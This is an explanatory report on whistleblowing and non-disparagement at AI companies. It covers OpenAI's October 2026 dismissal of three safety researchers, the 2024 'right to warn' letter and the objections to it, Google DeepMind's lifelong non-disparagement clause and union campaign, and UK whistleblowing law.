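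On the web page introducing the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) restated that current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. The company had never offered to lift this restriction. A rule of this kind was at issue when it dismissed three safety researchers nine months later.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. It later named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Early reports, including *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* (Kanchwala, 2026), said they were accused of sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told the Journal that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny,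 *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026).

The researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job and said he had received no further details. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as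 a corporation".

OpenAI rejected this on 9 October. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information the three had mishandled.

Much of what each side says could be true at once. Korbak's job may have been to talk to METR, and he may still have told it more than his managers had approved. OpenAI may also have had vague rules and applied them strictly to people it found inconvenient. To choose between these accounts, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what approval they needed, and whether colleagues who did similar things kept their jobs. OpenAI's statements don't include this information, and Korbak says he doesn't know either.

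Removing the non-disparagement clause could not have prevented the dispute, because OpenAI accused the three of mishandling information, not of criticising it, and its confidentiality rules had stayed in force. The 2026 policy would not clearly have protected them either, because it lets staff go to government bodies without permission, and METR is not a government body. The promise against retaliation would apply if OpenAI acted because they had raised safety concerns, but the two sides disagree about OpenAI's motive.

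The three researchers were at least able to object in public. Before May 2024, departing staff who wanted that freedom had to refuse to sign the exit papers and risk losing their vested equity. The researchers' criticism is some evidence that OpenAI has kept to the change, although it isn't clear from the press accounts what papers, if any, OpenAI asked them to sign.

The three also wrote in their letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged the remaining staff from disagreeing openly about safety. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) also highlighted this effect. The fear is reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. Safety researchers who work with outside evaluators have to decide what they may send to those evaluators, and they have learned from the company's public account only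 that three colleagues got it wrong.

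## What did the June 2024 "right to warn" letter ask for?

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked AI companies to promise four things: to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with people outside the company, to accept open criticism, and not to punish staff who make confidential information public after other routes have failed.

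The letter came out on 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI released most former staff from their non-disparagement clauses, so OpenAI had already met much of the first demand. The other demands concerned confidentiality, which OpenAI had not relaxed.

### The argument

The signatories began with AI's potential benefits and then listed its risks: deeper inequality, manipulation and misinformation, and a loss of control over autonomous systems that could end in human extinction. They noted that AI companies, governments and other experts had already acknowledged these risks, rather than trying to prove them. They argued that the companies know the most about the risks but have only weak obligations to share what they know, and that confidentiality agreements bind the staff who could share it. Those agreements let employees raise concerns only with the company, which may be failing to address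 them. The signatories also doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could outweigh the companies' financial reasons to avoid oversight.

The remark about governance applied most obviously to OpenAI, which was controlled by a non-profit board that had fired Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days. One signatory, Carroll Wainwright, left OpenAI in June 2024 and said his faith in the non-profit structure had "significantly waned", according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

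Another signatory, Jacob Hilton, gave an example in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in his blog post *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI had published a Preparedness Framework, its procedure for testing models for dangerous abilities. Hilton thought it was thorough, but he pointed out that the team might not get enough time to apply it properly. OpenAI would then have broken a public commitment without necessarily breaking any law. An engineer who noticed could complain only to OpenAI, and the public would still believe that the company had done the tests as promised.

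### The four promises

William Saunders, a signatory who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling far more capable AI, explained each promise in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* and matched it to a kind of information. He described the promises as principles, not laws, and said they would need more detail before anyone could apply them.

| Promise | Information covered, according to Saunders | Who could receive it |
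|---|---|---|
| No agreements against criticism | Public facts and personal opinions | Anyone |
| An anonymous route | Confidential information related to a concern | The board, regulators and an independent body |
| Open criticism | The same, except trade secrets and other intellectual property | Those three and the public |
| No retaliation once other routes fail | All confidential information related to a concern | The public |

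Under the promise on criticism, a company would not "enter into or enforce" any agreement that prohibits disparagement or criticism for risk-related concerns. Nor would it retaliate by "hindering any vested economic benefit". The word "hindering" is important because OpenAI could leave a critic's units intact and still exclude that person from tender offers. Saunders complained that OpenAI had not ruled this out. He told TIME that by giving an interview he might lose access to vested equity worth millions of dollars. (OpenAI changed its rules on tender offers later that month.)

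Saunders defined a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in future. This definition is broad, but a company could keep the promise and still forbid former staff to criticise its pay or managers.

The wording also lets a company keep clauses that people have already signed, as long as it firmly commits not to enforce them. OpenAI's notices to former staff differed on this point, according to messages that Mowshowitz quotes. The company told Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, that it was "releasing" him from the non-disparagement provision. Saunders reported weaker wording, that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Because a company can change its intentions, this second notice falls short even of the non-enforcement promise that the signatories wanted.

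A company would have to provide a "verifiably anonymous process" for current and former employees to raise concerns, meaning they could check for themselves that nobody could identify them. In Saunders's ideal version, a report goes simultaneously to every board member, any relevant regulator, and a technical expert at a government body without regulatory powers, so that no single recipient can suppress it. His example of a bad system is a phone line to one board member, who can tell who is calling and can suppress anything embarrassing.

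The independent body would keep the company's secrets. Ideally, Saunders wrote, it would also have enough standing to announce, without giving details, that it had received several concerns about an issue and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. Employees could send it trade secrets relevant to a concern, but not unrelated ones in the hope that they would leak.

The signatories left the company to build this system, and they did not name the independent body or say who would judge whether it was "appropriate". Anonymity also has a practical limit, because if only three people have seen a test result, even good software will not hide which of them probably reported it.

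The experience of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher fired by OpenAI, suggests why staff might want anonymity even when writing to their own board. By his account, as summarised by Mowshowitz, he received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking information, and told him that the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again. This is only Aschenbrenner's side of the story, and OpenAI had not responded when Mowshowitz wrote, more than a week after Aschenbrenner made it public.

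The promise of open criticism would let staff take their concerns to the public as long as trade secrets were "appropriately protected". Saunders limited trade secrets to information about how a company's systems work that a rival could use to copy them. Confidential information is a much wider category and can include anything that isn't public. For example, if managers said openly inside a company that they didn't care whether its AI made fair decisions, an employee who repeated this outside would breach a broad confidentiality agreement but wouldn't help any competitor. Saunders wanted companies to allow that kind of disclosure.

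He also wanted companies to keep the promise in practice, and gave examples of how they could break it. In one, a company invites staff to post each month about its safety work, "warts and all", and then quietly reprimands anyone who posts something negative. In another, a company fires an employee for a research paper that criticises the AI industry using only public information. But the promise would not protect an employee who used the monthly posts to attack her manager over something unrelated to the systems she was building.

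The signatories did not define trade secrets in the letter, which leaves companies a good deal of room to interpret the term. Test results for an unreleased model would probably not help a rival copy it, so staff could discuss them under Saunders's definition. The company could reply that the results reveal how far its research has progressed. If the company alone decides what counts as a trade secret, it can keep secret most of what a worried employee would want to disclose.

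The last and most controversial promise was that a company would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risk "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that nobody should release such information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if the company had one. If it did not, staff "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

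That condition would have mattered immediately in June 2024. OpenAI had opened its anonymous Integrity Line in April, but the company says its own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and that it may share some with the board's audit committee. Reports did not automatically reach a regulator or an independent body, so by the signatories' standard OpenAI's staff could have gone straight to the press. A company that disliked this could build the process, and Mowshowitz understood the demand as a way to get companies to do so.

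The promises on open criticism and on public disclosure partly conflict, so a company that adopted both would have to decide which one prevailed. On Saunders's reading, staff could already tell the public about confidential matters that were not trade secrets, and would need the last resort only for trade secrets. But the signatories also wrote that concerns should "initially" go through the anonymous process once it existed, and made no exception for concerns that didn't involve trade secrets.

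### Who signed

Kokotajlo, who had risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers, organised the letter with Daniel Ziegler, an OpenAI engineer from 2018 to 2021. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, represented the group without charge. AIWI reports that Lessig approached Kokotajlo after reading about the exit papers.

| Employer | Current, named | Current, anonymous | Former, named | Former, anonymous | Total |
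|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 13 |

The five named former OpenAI employees were Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Wainwright and Ziegler. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Kokotajlo said in a New York Times story, which the NZ Herald also ran, that they feared retaliation. That explanation is his rather than theirs, though it is hard to think of a better one. As Mowshowitz noted, four people were a small share of OpenAI's staff, so the letter shows that some employees were worried but not how many.

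Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, where he worked on AI safety. Neel Nanda still worked there and was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. He wrote that he signed "NOT because I currently have anything I want to warn about" at DeepMind or at Anthropic, where he had worked earlier. He signed because he thought artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most valuable work better than people) would have enormous consequences, and any lab trying to build it had to earn the public's trust. He thought a protected right to report dangers was a first step. He particularly wanted to make clear that the letter wasn't only about OpenAI.

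Nanda's signature is therefore not evidence of wrongdoing at DeepMind, but it does mean that one of the company's researchers had publicly asked for an end to agreements that bar risk-related criticism more than two years before the 2026 dispute. AIWI reports that Nanda still works at DeepMind and leads the team that studies the inner workings of neural networks.

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who pioneered the methods behind modern AI, endorsed the letter, as did Stuart Russell, a well-known computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Hinton had left Google to speak more freely about AI's dangers, as Android Authority noted in *AI insiders call for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024).

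### Objections and replies

Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought the letter was sensible in spirit but seriously mistaken in substance. He accepted that some form of whistleblower protection had to exist, but wrote that disclosing a laboratory's confidential information "can be outright dangerous" and that the signatories were asking for "carte blanche to make disclosures at will".

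Testimony that Saunders gave a few months later illustrates Achiam's concern. In September 2024, he told a US Senate subcommittee that, for long periods, hundreds of engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4 (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). The public had good reason to want to know this, but an employee who published the details before the weakness was fixed might have helped a thief.

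"Carte blanche" is still an exaggeration. Even Mowshowitz, who opposed the last promise as written, said that promise was "not at all carte blanche". The signatories wanted staff to use an adequate internal process first and to disclose no more than necessary. Saunders said it would be bad conduct for an employee to ignore such a process and post a rant containing intellectual property.

But Achiam was right about the employee's judgment, since safety staff can misjudge a risk. The signatories did not require that a concern be reasonable or even sincere. This gap is easy to fill. Sayidali and colleagues note that the whistleblower bills now before Congress hold workers to a reasonable-belief standard, which protects honest mistakes but excludes wild guesses.

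Achiam would have preferred a promise that covered discussing risk only without confidential material. He argued that AI researchers had always been free to do this, with their leaders' support, as long as they kept secrets. That was not true for people leaving OpenAI until May 2024, because of the exit papers. His narrower promise would also have left the main restriction, confidentiality, in place. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, wrote that confidentiality agreements were among the biggest obstacles to criticism, since they cover anything a person has observed inside a company. In her experience, the laboratories' informal power was another obstacle, because they can be less keen to work with a critic. A promise against retaliation is unlikely to change that.

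The signatories did not say who decides that the internal routes have failed, so in practice the employee decides. Saunders partly answered this with an example in which company policy allows 30 days for a response explaining how the company will deal with a concern. The employee waits, hears nothing, and then talks to a reporter while revealing as little as possible. A deadline works well when the company doesn't respond, but it doesn't resolve a case where the company replies on the twenty-ninth day that it has looked into the matter and disagrees. The employee may then think the process has failed, though the company will think it has worked. The independent body would be the obvious judge, but the signatories gave it no such role.

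Mowshowitz concluded that the last promise went too far. He doubted that any promise not to retaliate would be credible, and he thought the threat of leaks would do a lot of damage. He would have pressed companies to adopt only the first three promises, and left employees to decide for themselves whether a danger was grave enough to break the rules and take the consequences. But he thought it highly reasonable to ask that companies at least not sue or blacklist people for sounding the alarm.

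Mowshowitz's alternative would discourage frivolous leaks, since few people would ruin themselves over a minor complaint. But it would also silence people with sound concerns who can't risk losing everything. He cited Kokotajlo as an example, but Kokotajlo disclosed no confidential information, so his refusal to sign is weak evidence that anyone would face dismissal and a lawsuit to reveal a hidden danger.

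Achiam also warned that the letter would backfire on safety staff, who rely on colleagues to tell them things. "Good luck getting product staff to add you to meetings," he wrote, if they expect you to sink their launch or attack it afterwards. TIME quoted him as calling the letter "a massive crack" in the trust this requires. This is probably the best of the objections, because a company that forbids retaliation still can't make engineers confide in safety staff.

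Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues there had sought out Askell's view on ethical concerns before launches, knowing that it might cause delays. That is encouraging, but it shows only that colleagues will tolerate someone who may object inside the company, not that they would be as open with someone who might later go to a newspaper. Mowshowitz made the same distinction. He thought that staff who see a serious danger have a duty to try to stop a launch from inside the company, but that breaking confidentiality needs a much stronger justification. The anonymous route would ease the problem somewhat, because colleagues would know that a regulator or independent body was likely to hear a concern before the press did.

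The argument from trust also depends on whether a company's leaders are trustworthy. Saunders told TIME that Altman was "very uncomfortable with oversight and accountability", while two of OpenAI's new board members, Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, had recently described Altman as "highly forthcoming". The signatories' case doesn't require Saunders to be right about Altman. Saunders also told TIME that with proper oversight it would not matter who ran the company.

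Other critics wanted the signatories to reveal more. CASMI's *The Open Letter*, from a research centre at Northwestern University, expressed disappointment that former employees had written about agreements they had signed instead of explaining the dangers of AI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint in the New York Times. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

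The signatories could fairly answer that confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving details, but readers couldn't check this, because people with nothing to reveal could say the same. Saunders's testimony about security suggests that at least one of them had something specific to report. He attached the letter to that testimony and asked the senators for "a clear point of contact, and legal protections for whistleblowing employees".

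### What OpenAI and Google answered

OpenAI responded on the day the letter came out. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial given the significance of this technology". In a statement to Android Authority, the company pointed to its anonymous hotline and to a new Safety and Security Committee led by board members and senior safety staff. Neither was the independent route the signatories had asked for, and Saunders objected that Altman sat on the committee.

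OpenAI also told Android Authority that it had released all former employees from non-disparagement agreements, whereas its 23 May statement had made an exception for mutual agreements. It made no concessions on confidentiality, saying that discussion must not endanger the security of its technology and that disclosures might reach "bad actors" and damage America's lead in AI. It did not commit to the four promises. Ziegler told CNN, as quoted by AIWI, that it was hard to tell from outside how seriously OpenAI took its commitments on safety testing.

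Google did not publicly answer the letter. A spokesperson declined to comment to the New York Times, and Google DeepMind did not respond to Time. Neither company said whether DeepMind's staff had signed agreements like those the letter asked companies to give up.

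## What does the Google DeepMind clause say, and how did the 2026 dispute unfold?

Some Google DeepMind employees in the UK promised in their employment contracts never to criticise the company in public, even after leaving. In November 2026 Google told staff that it would not enforce this promise against former employees, and said it had dropped the lifelong part from contracts for new recruits. In early December the promise was apparently still in existing staff's contracts.

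### What the clause covers

The best evidence comes from a Washington Post report of 3 November. The newspaper examined one contract and interviewed two current employees, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), one of several accounts of that report. The non-disparagement promise continued after employment ended, with no end date, according to a Polish account, Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026).

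Steinhorn reported that Liguori also shared her employment agreement when she resigned. The Post may have examined the same document, so these accounts may describe a single contract.

The clause protects DeepMind in Steinhorn's paraphrase, but Google in accounts of the Post's report. This matters for Liguori because many of her complaints concerned Project Nimbus, a Google cloud contract. If the clause protected only DeepMind, she could have denounced Nimbus without breaking it. She evidently understood it more broadly. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that she told the BBC she was in principle forbidden to criticise Google for her whole life.

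Some other questions can't be answered without the clause's exact wording, such as whether it covers remarks that were not meant to do harm and whether it exempts reports to regulators. OpenAI's clause turned out to be slightly narrower than first reported, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on a paraphrase of Google's.

The evidence that the promise was lifelong is stronger. The Post saw it in a contract, and Liguori described it independently to the BBC. Google's response also implies it, because Google would have had no reason to remove a post-employment ban from new contracts if the old ones had never contained one.

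Google has not disclosed how many people signed the clause. Accounts of the Post's report mention only some staff in the UK, though Breese writes as if Google employees in general had signed it. DeepMind has about 1,200 employees in London, by Steinhorn's count. The number of people bound by the clause could be well below that, since some employees may never have signed it, or above it, since people who signed and then left are still bound. It is also unclear when DeepMind began using the clause, but if it was in Liguori's original contract, it dates from May 2023, when she joined, or earlier.

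### The military contracts behind the dispute

Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and in 2018 the company promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google removed the pledge from its public website in February 2025 (Fortune, 2026). An anonymous DeepMind employee told WIRED that when they joined, "we really made a big deal about the principles" (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot*, 2026).

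By April 2026 Google was close to an agreement that would let the Pentagon use Gemini, its main AI model, on classified networks. More than 600 employees petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. DeepMind staff did much of the organising and made up roughly two-fifths of the signatories, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. Quartz (2026) reported that at least 18 signatories held senior posts, some as high as vice-president. The petitioners also wanted Google to disclose its current Pentagon contracts in full and to set up a permanent ethics board that included employees.

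The petitioners argued that Google could not supervise classified work. Classified networks are not connected to the public internet, so Google cannot see how its models are used there. Even if a contract prohibited certain uses, Google would have to trust the Pentagon to comply. The petitioners concluded that Google should reject all classified work, because otherwise "such uses may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

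Google signed the agreement on Monday 27 April, the day the petition became news. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) gives the time as 4 p.m., citing an unnamed person familiar with the deal. A Google spokesperson described the deal as an amendment to an existing Pentagon contract. It allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", which Breese reports could include mission planning and weapons targeting. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements about AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

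At least one objector sought different terms instead of an outright refusal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes drafting a counteroffer that experts in military and surveillance law had praised. The author sent it to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it before Google signed. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign. The author left because the contract placed no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance with AI.

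Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider, however, told the New York Times in April that the company remained committed to a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight". Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can hold a principle without writing it into a contract, but a principle left out of the contract does not restrict what the Pentagon may do.

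### Liguori's resignation

Liguori's activism began well before the Pentagon agreement. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote a letter to her immediate colleagues asking how they could work on "AI for good" without discussing Nimbus. Breese's publication has seen the letter. She asked to raise the subject at a team meeting, but says a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles about Nimbus in internal channels. She says the company deleted those containing the word "genocide", citing a policy against "aggressive language". Google has said that Nimbus is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads".

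Biddle reported that Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and holiday. She officially resigned on 20 October. In her resignation letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer believed DeepMind's technology would have a net positive effect on society. Her objection had grown beyond particular contracts, as she thought a race to deploy AI agents was itself harmful in the present political situation.

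Liguori told the BBC that she had decided to disregard the clause, and she then gave interviews. In one of them, she told Ette Media that Google's own staff and outside consultants had warned the company that Nimbus could contribute to human rights violations, and that the consultants had advised against supplying AI tools. Liguori joined two years after Google signed the contract, so she must have learned this from documents or other people.

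She was one of two DeepMind researchers who resigned in October over the company's military work, according to IBTimes UK. EconoTimes cited a BBC report that others had left or were preparing to leave.

Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, had already criticised the Pentagon agreement in April. He wrote on X that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work there and that the deal quite clearly violated Google's old motto, "don't be evil", according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. In a public post on 21 October, reproduced by Ette Media, he congratulated Liguori on her courage in resigning and wrote that the contracts left staff "scared to speak out" about AI safety and the use of AI in war. He wrote this nearly two weeks before the Post's report.

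Kirsch made his criticism in April under his own name while working at DeepMind, which is some evidence against the claim that the contracts silenced its staff. He may not have signed the clause, or he may have signed it and spoken anyway. Either way, we can infer little from the people who speak out about how many others kept quiet. The petition is also weak evidence on this point, because it is much safer for staff to sign a request to their own chief executive than to criticise the company on television.

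### The protest inside DeepMind

After Liguori's UK colleagues found similar clauses in their own contracts, dozens of them discussed the matter on an internal messaging platform, one employee told the Post. Spider's Web reports that some openly criticised the clause, while others posted emojis alluding to *1984*, George Orwell's novel about a surveillance state.

If "dozens" means fewer than a hundred, the discussion involved at most about 8 per cent of the London office. That is too few to show what most staff think, but people may hesitate to complain about their employer on a platform it runs.

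The two employees who spoke to the Post linked the clause to the public's need for information. "This technology is just really consequential and it's also changing really fast," one of them said, as quoted by Wilkins. The employee added that the public deserved to know about actual and potential harms, and that "often this is the only way" people found out.

Removing the non-disparagement clause would only partly meet that need, because staff would still have a duty of confidentiality to Google. Nobody in the dispute is reported to have asked Google to waive that duty.

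Both employees insisted on anonymity because they feared retaliation, which Spider's Web considers telling in a story about freedom of speech. The fear is probably real, but it's unclear how much of it comes from the clause. Current employees at most companies would ask for anonymity before criticising management to a national newspaper, whether or not they were bound by a clause that applies after they leave.

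Spider's Web also points out that an employee who criticises a company isn't automatically impartial, and may misjudge a risk or lack the full business context. That is a reason to hear Google's answer too, but it doesn't justify preventing the criticism, particularly when Google has far more opportunity than a departing engineer to make its case publicly.

### How Google responded

Google made a statement about enforcement, changed its contracts for new recruits, and pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns.

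The statement about enforcement came from an executive who told UK staff that Google would not use the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Breese presents this as a promise about the future. Radar Digital reports that Google "does not apply the restriction to former employees", which could describe only what the company has done so far. The difference matters to someone thinking of resigning, because a company that has never sued a critic may still sue the next one. Google is not known to have taken any action against Liguori, the obvious test case.

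The executive's assurance also covers only former staff, so it does not protect an employee who wants to criticise a military contract and keep working at DeepMind. International Business Times reported that employees told the Post they did not want to rely on an executive's word, because they would still be unsure what they could safely say.

A spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently changed its contracts for new recruits. According to Radar Digital, Google removed the section that extended the ban beyond employment. This implies that the ban still applies during employment, although Google may have made other, unreported changes. Many employers expect current staff not to attack them in public, so a ban during employment is much less unusual than a lifelong one.

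| Group | Public criticism while employed | Public criticism after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Former staff who signed the old clause | No longer relevant | Forbidden by the contract, but Google says it does not enforce this |
| Current staff who signed the old clause | Forbidden | Forbidden by the contract, with the same assurance once they leave |
| New recruits | Apparently still forbidden | Allowed |

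It isn't clear whether Google changed the new contracts because of the protest. Breese credits Liguori with helping to force a reversal, and the timing supports this, since the executive's statement came about two weeks after Liguori resigned. But the spokesperson said only that the change was recent, so Google could have made it before she resigned. In that case, the company had already decided that it didn't need a lifelong ban but left it in place for everyone who had signed.

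Google also told the Post that it has internal channels for raising concerns. Liguori's experience suggests these work poorly for objections to the company's business. By her account, she raised Nimbus with her team and asked for a meeting, and then saw her posts deleted. Google might reasonably answer that it was moderating the tone of internal discussion and that she could still object in milder words. DeepMind had not published its policy on raising concerns as of January 2026, so outsiders couldn't check what the channels cover or who decides the outcome. The employees who complained to the Post wanted to speak to the public, which internal channels don't let them do.

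### Have the existing contracts changed?

In early November they had not, and staff were still asking Google to amend them.

On 1 December, Steinhorn wrote that the company was "looking to retroactively amend" the contracts, particularly the lifelong non-disparagement clauses, as a result of Liguori's campaign. This is the most recent report, but Steinhorn does not say where the information came from. The article draws on interviews with Liguori and two anonymous union supporters and is openly sympathetic to them. Google is not known to have confirmed the plan. Even if the report is right, it describes only an intention to amend the contracts, so employees who signed the clause should assume it is still in theirs until they receive something in writing.

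Amending employment contracts might not help people who have already left, such as Liguori. Google could write to them individually to release them from the promise, as OpenAI did with most of its former staff in May 2024. Steinhorn does not report whether Google intends to do this.

### The union campaign

DeepMind's London staff are also trying to unionise, mainly because of the military contracts. The effort began in February 2025, when Google withdrew its pledge on weapons, according to the WIRED report that Bot Mutiny summarises. In May 2026 employees asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, as their joint representatives. Fortune reported that they gave Google ten working days to agree or accept mediated talks before starting a formal legal process.

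The two sides then held meetings but did not reach agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had treated the request as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a DeepMind spokesperson, replied that the company had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had listened to employees on both sides of the question. Staff told Steinhorn that managers at first argued that unions were undemocratic but became more cautious after the publicity over Liguori.

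On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the UK body that handles disputes over union recognition. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot that would bind Google. Bot Mutiny puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000, all in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn writes that the union would represent 1,200. Steinhorn reported on 1 December that staff would vote soon but gave no date. The organisers hope that more than half of the office will take part.

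Employees most want Google to stop the US Defense Department and the Israeli military from using its AI, according to Outlook Business' *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google’s Pentagon Partnership*. They also want Google to restore its 2018 pledge, create an independent ethics body, and let staff refuse projects they find morally objectionable.

The non-disparagement clause is not on that list, and Steinhorn's interviewees did not name it as one of the union's aims either. Employees had drawn up their demands in the spring, months before Liguori's resignation led colleagues to look at their contracts. The campaigns overlap, since Liguori took part in the union effort before she left. The organisers could still add the clause to their demands if they win the ballot.

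They might not be able to make Google negotiate over it. Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind's legal position is that a union could bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and working hours, not over which contracts or technologies staff work on. The clause concerns neither pay nor hours, so the same argument would probably exclude it too. Google could still choose to discuss the clause, and deleting a promise it says it doesn't enforce would be a much smaller concession than withdrawing from its agreement with the Pentagon.

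## Could the companies have enforced these clauses in court?

Google could not have enforced DeepMind's clause against a former employee for making a protected disclosure, because UK law voids such clauses insofar as they prevent those disclosures. It could have sued over most other criticism, though it might not have won much. OpenAI faced fewer obstacles in the United States. Several laws there let staff report offences to the authorities regardless of what they had signed, but hardly any protected a public warning about something lawful.

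No court is known to have ruled on either company's clause, so any answer has to come from general legal rules. InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Washington Post's report, says it is unclear whether Google could lawfully use its clause against staff.

### What UK law protects

Parliament created protected disclosures in 1998, when it added Part IVA to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. To make one, a worker must disclose information and reasonably believe both that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a failure of a listed kind. The original list covers crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, miscarriages of justice, dangers to anyone's health or safety, damage to the environment, and the deliberate concealment of any of these.

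The list includes danger separately from crime, so a worker in Britain can report a danger that breaks no law. The worker can also report a failure in another country, or one that has not happened yet but is "likely".

The law can also protect a worker who is mistaken. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a lecturer could rely on a reasonable belief that he was reporting a crime, even if the facts did not amount to one. But the same court held in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018) that a statement needs enough factual content to tend to show the failure, so a bare opinion such as "This laboratory is reckless" would not qualify.

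The tests become stricter when the worker goes outside the company, and strictest for the press.

| Recipient | What the worker must show in addition |
|---|---|
| Employer | Nothing more |
| Lawyer | That the worker was obtaining legal advice |
| "Prescribed person", usually a regulator | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true and falls within that body's remit |
| Press or public | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true; no purpose of personal gain; that going public was reasonable; and either an earlier report of much the same information to the employer or a prescribed person, a reasonable fear of retaliation for making such a report, or a likely cover-up where no prescribed person covers the problem |
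| Press or public, about an "exceptionally serious" failure | The same belief, purpose and reasonableness, but no earlier report, fear of retaliation or likely cover-up |

A social media post has to meet the same tests as a newspaper interview, according to the government's guidance *Whistleblowing: for prescribed persons* (2026).

AI staff have no obvious regulator to approach. In November 2025, the government's *Whistleblowing: list of prescribed people and bodies* (2025) included no AI regulator, nor the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The government later added the regulator of private security firms, according to *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place* (2026). The nearest fit for a dangerous model is probably the Health and Safety Executive, whose remit includes public safety "in connection with the activities of persons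 at work". That is broad enough in principle, but the Executive doesn't specialise in AI. Workers can also go to their MP.

Former staff have the same protection. The Act's definition of a worker includes someone whose employment has ended, and in *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006) the Court of Appeal let a former employee sue over how the bank had treated her after she left. In *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013), an appeal tribunal accepted that a person can make a protected disclosure after leaving.

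Under section 43J, any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer is "void in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. This applies to a contract signed at hiring and to a settlement signed at departure. The section doesn't distinguish between terms about secrecy and terms about criticism, so it covers non-disparagement clauses as well as confidentiality agreements. But the words "in so far as" leave the rest of the clause in force, and an employee who reads only the contract may never learn that the exception exists.

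### What the Employment Rights Act 2025 changes

The new Act does very little for someone worried about AI. On 6 April 2026 it added sexual harassment to the list of failures that a worker can report, according to the government factsheet *Employment Rights Act 2025*. Before that, a worker had to report it under another heading, such as danger to health and safety.

The Act also adds section 202A to the 1996 Act. This section will void terms that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination, or about how their employer responded. The government's consultation paper *Make Work Pay* (2026) confirms that this includes non-disparagement clauses. A worker will be able to speak to anyone, including a newspaper, without first meeting the tests for a protected disclosure, unless the agreement falls within an exception that ministers have yet to define.

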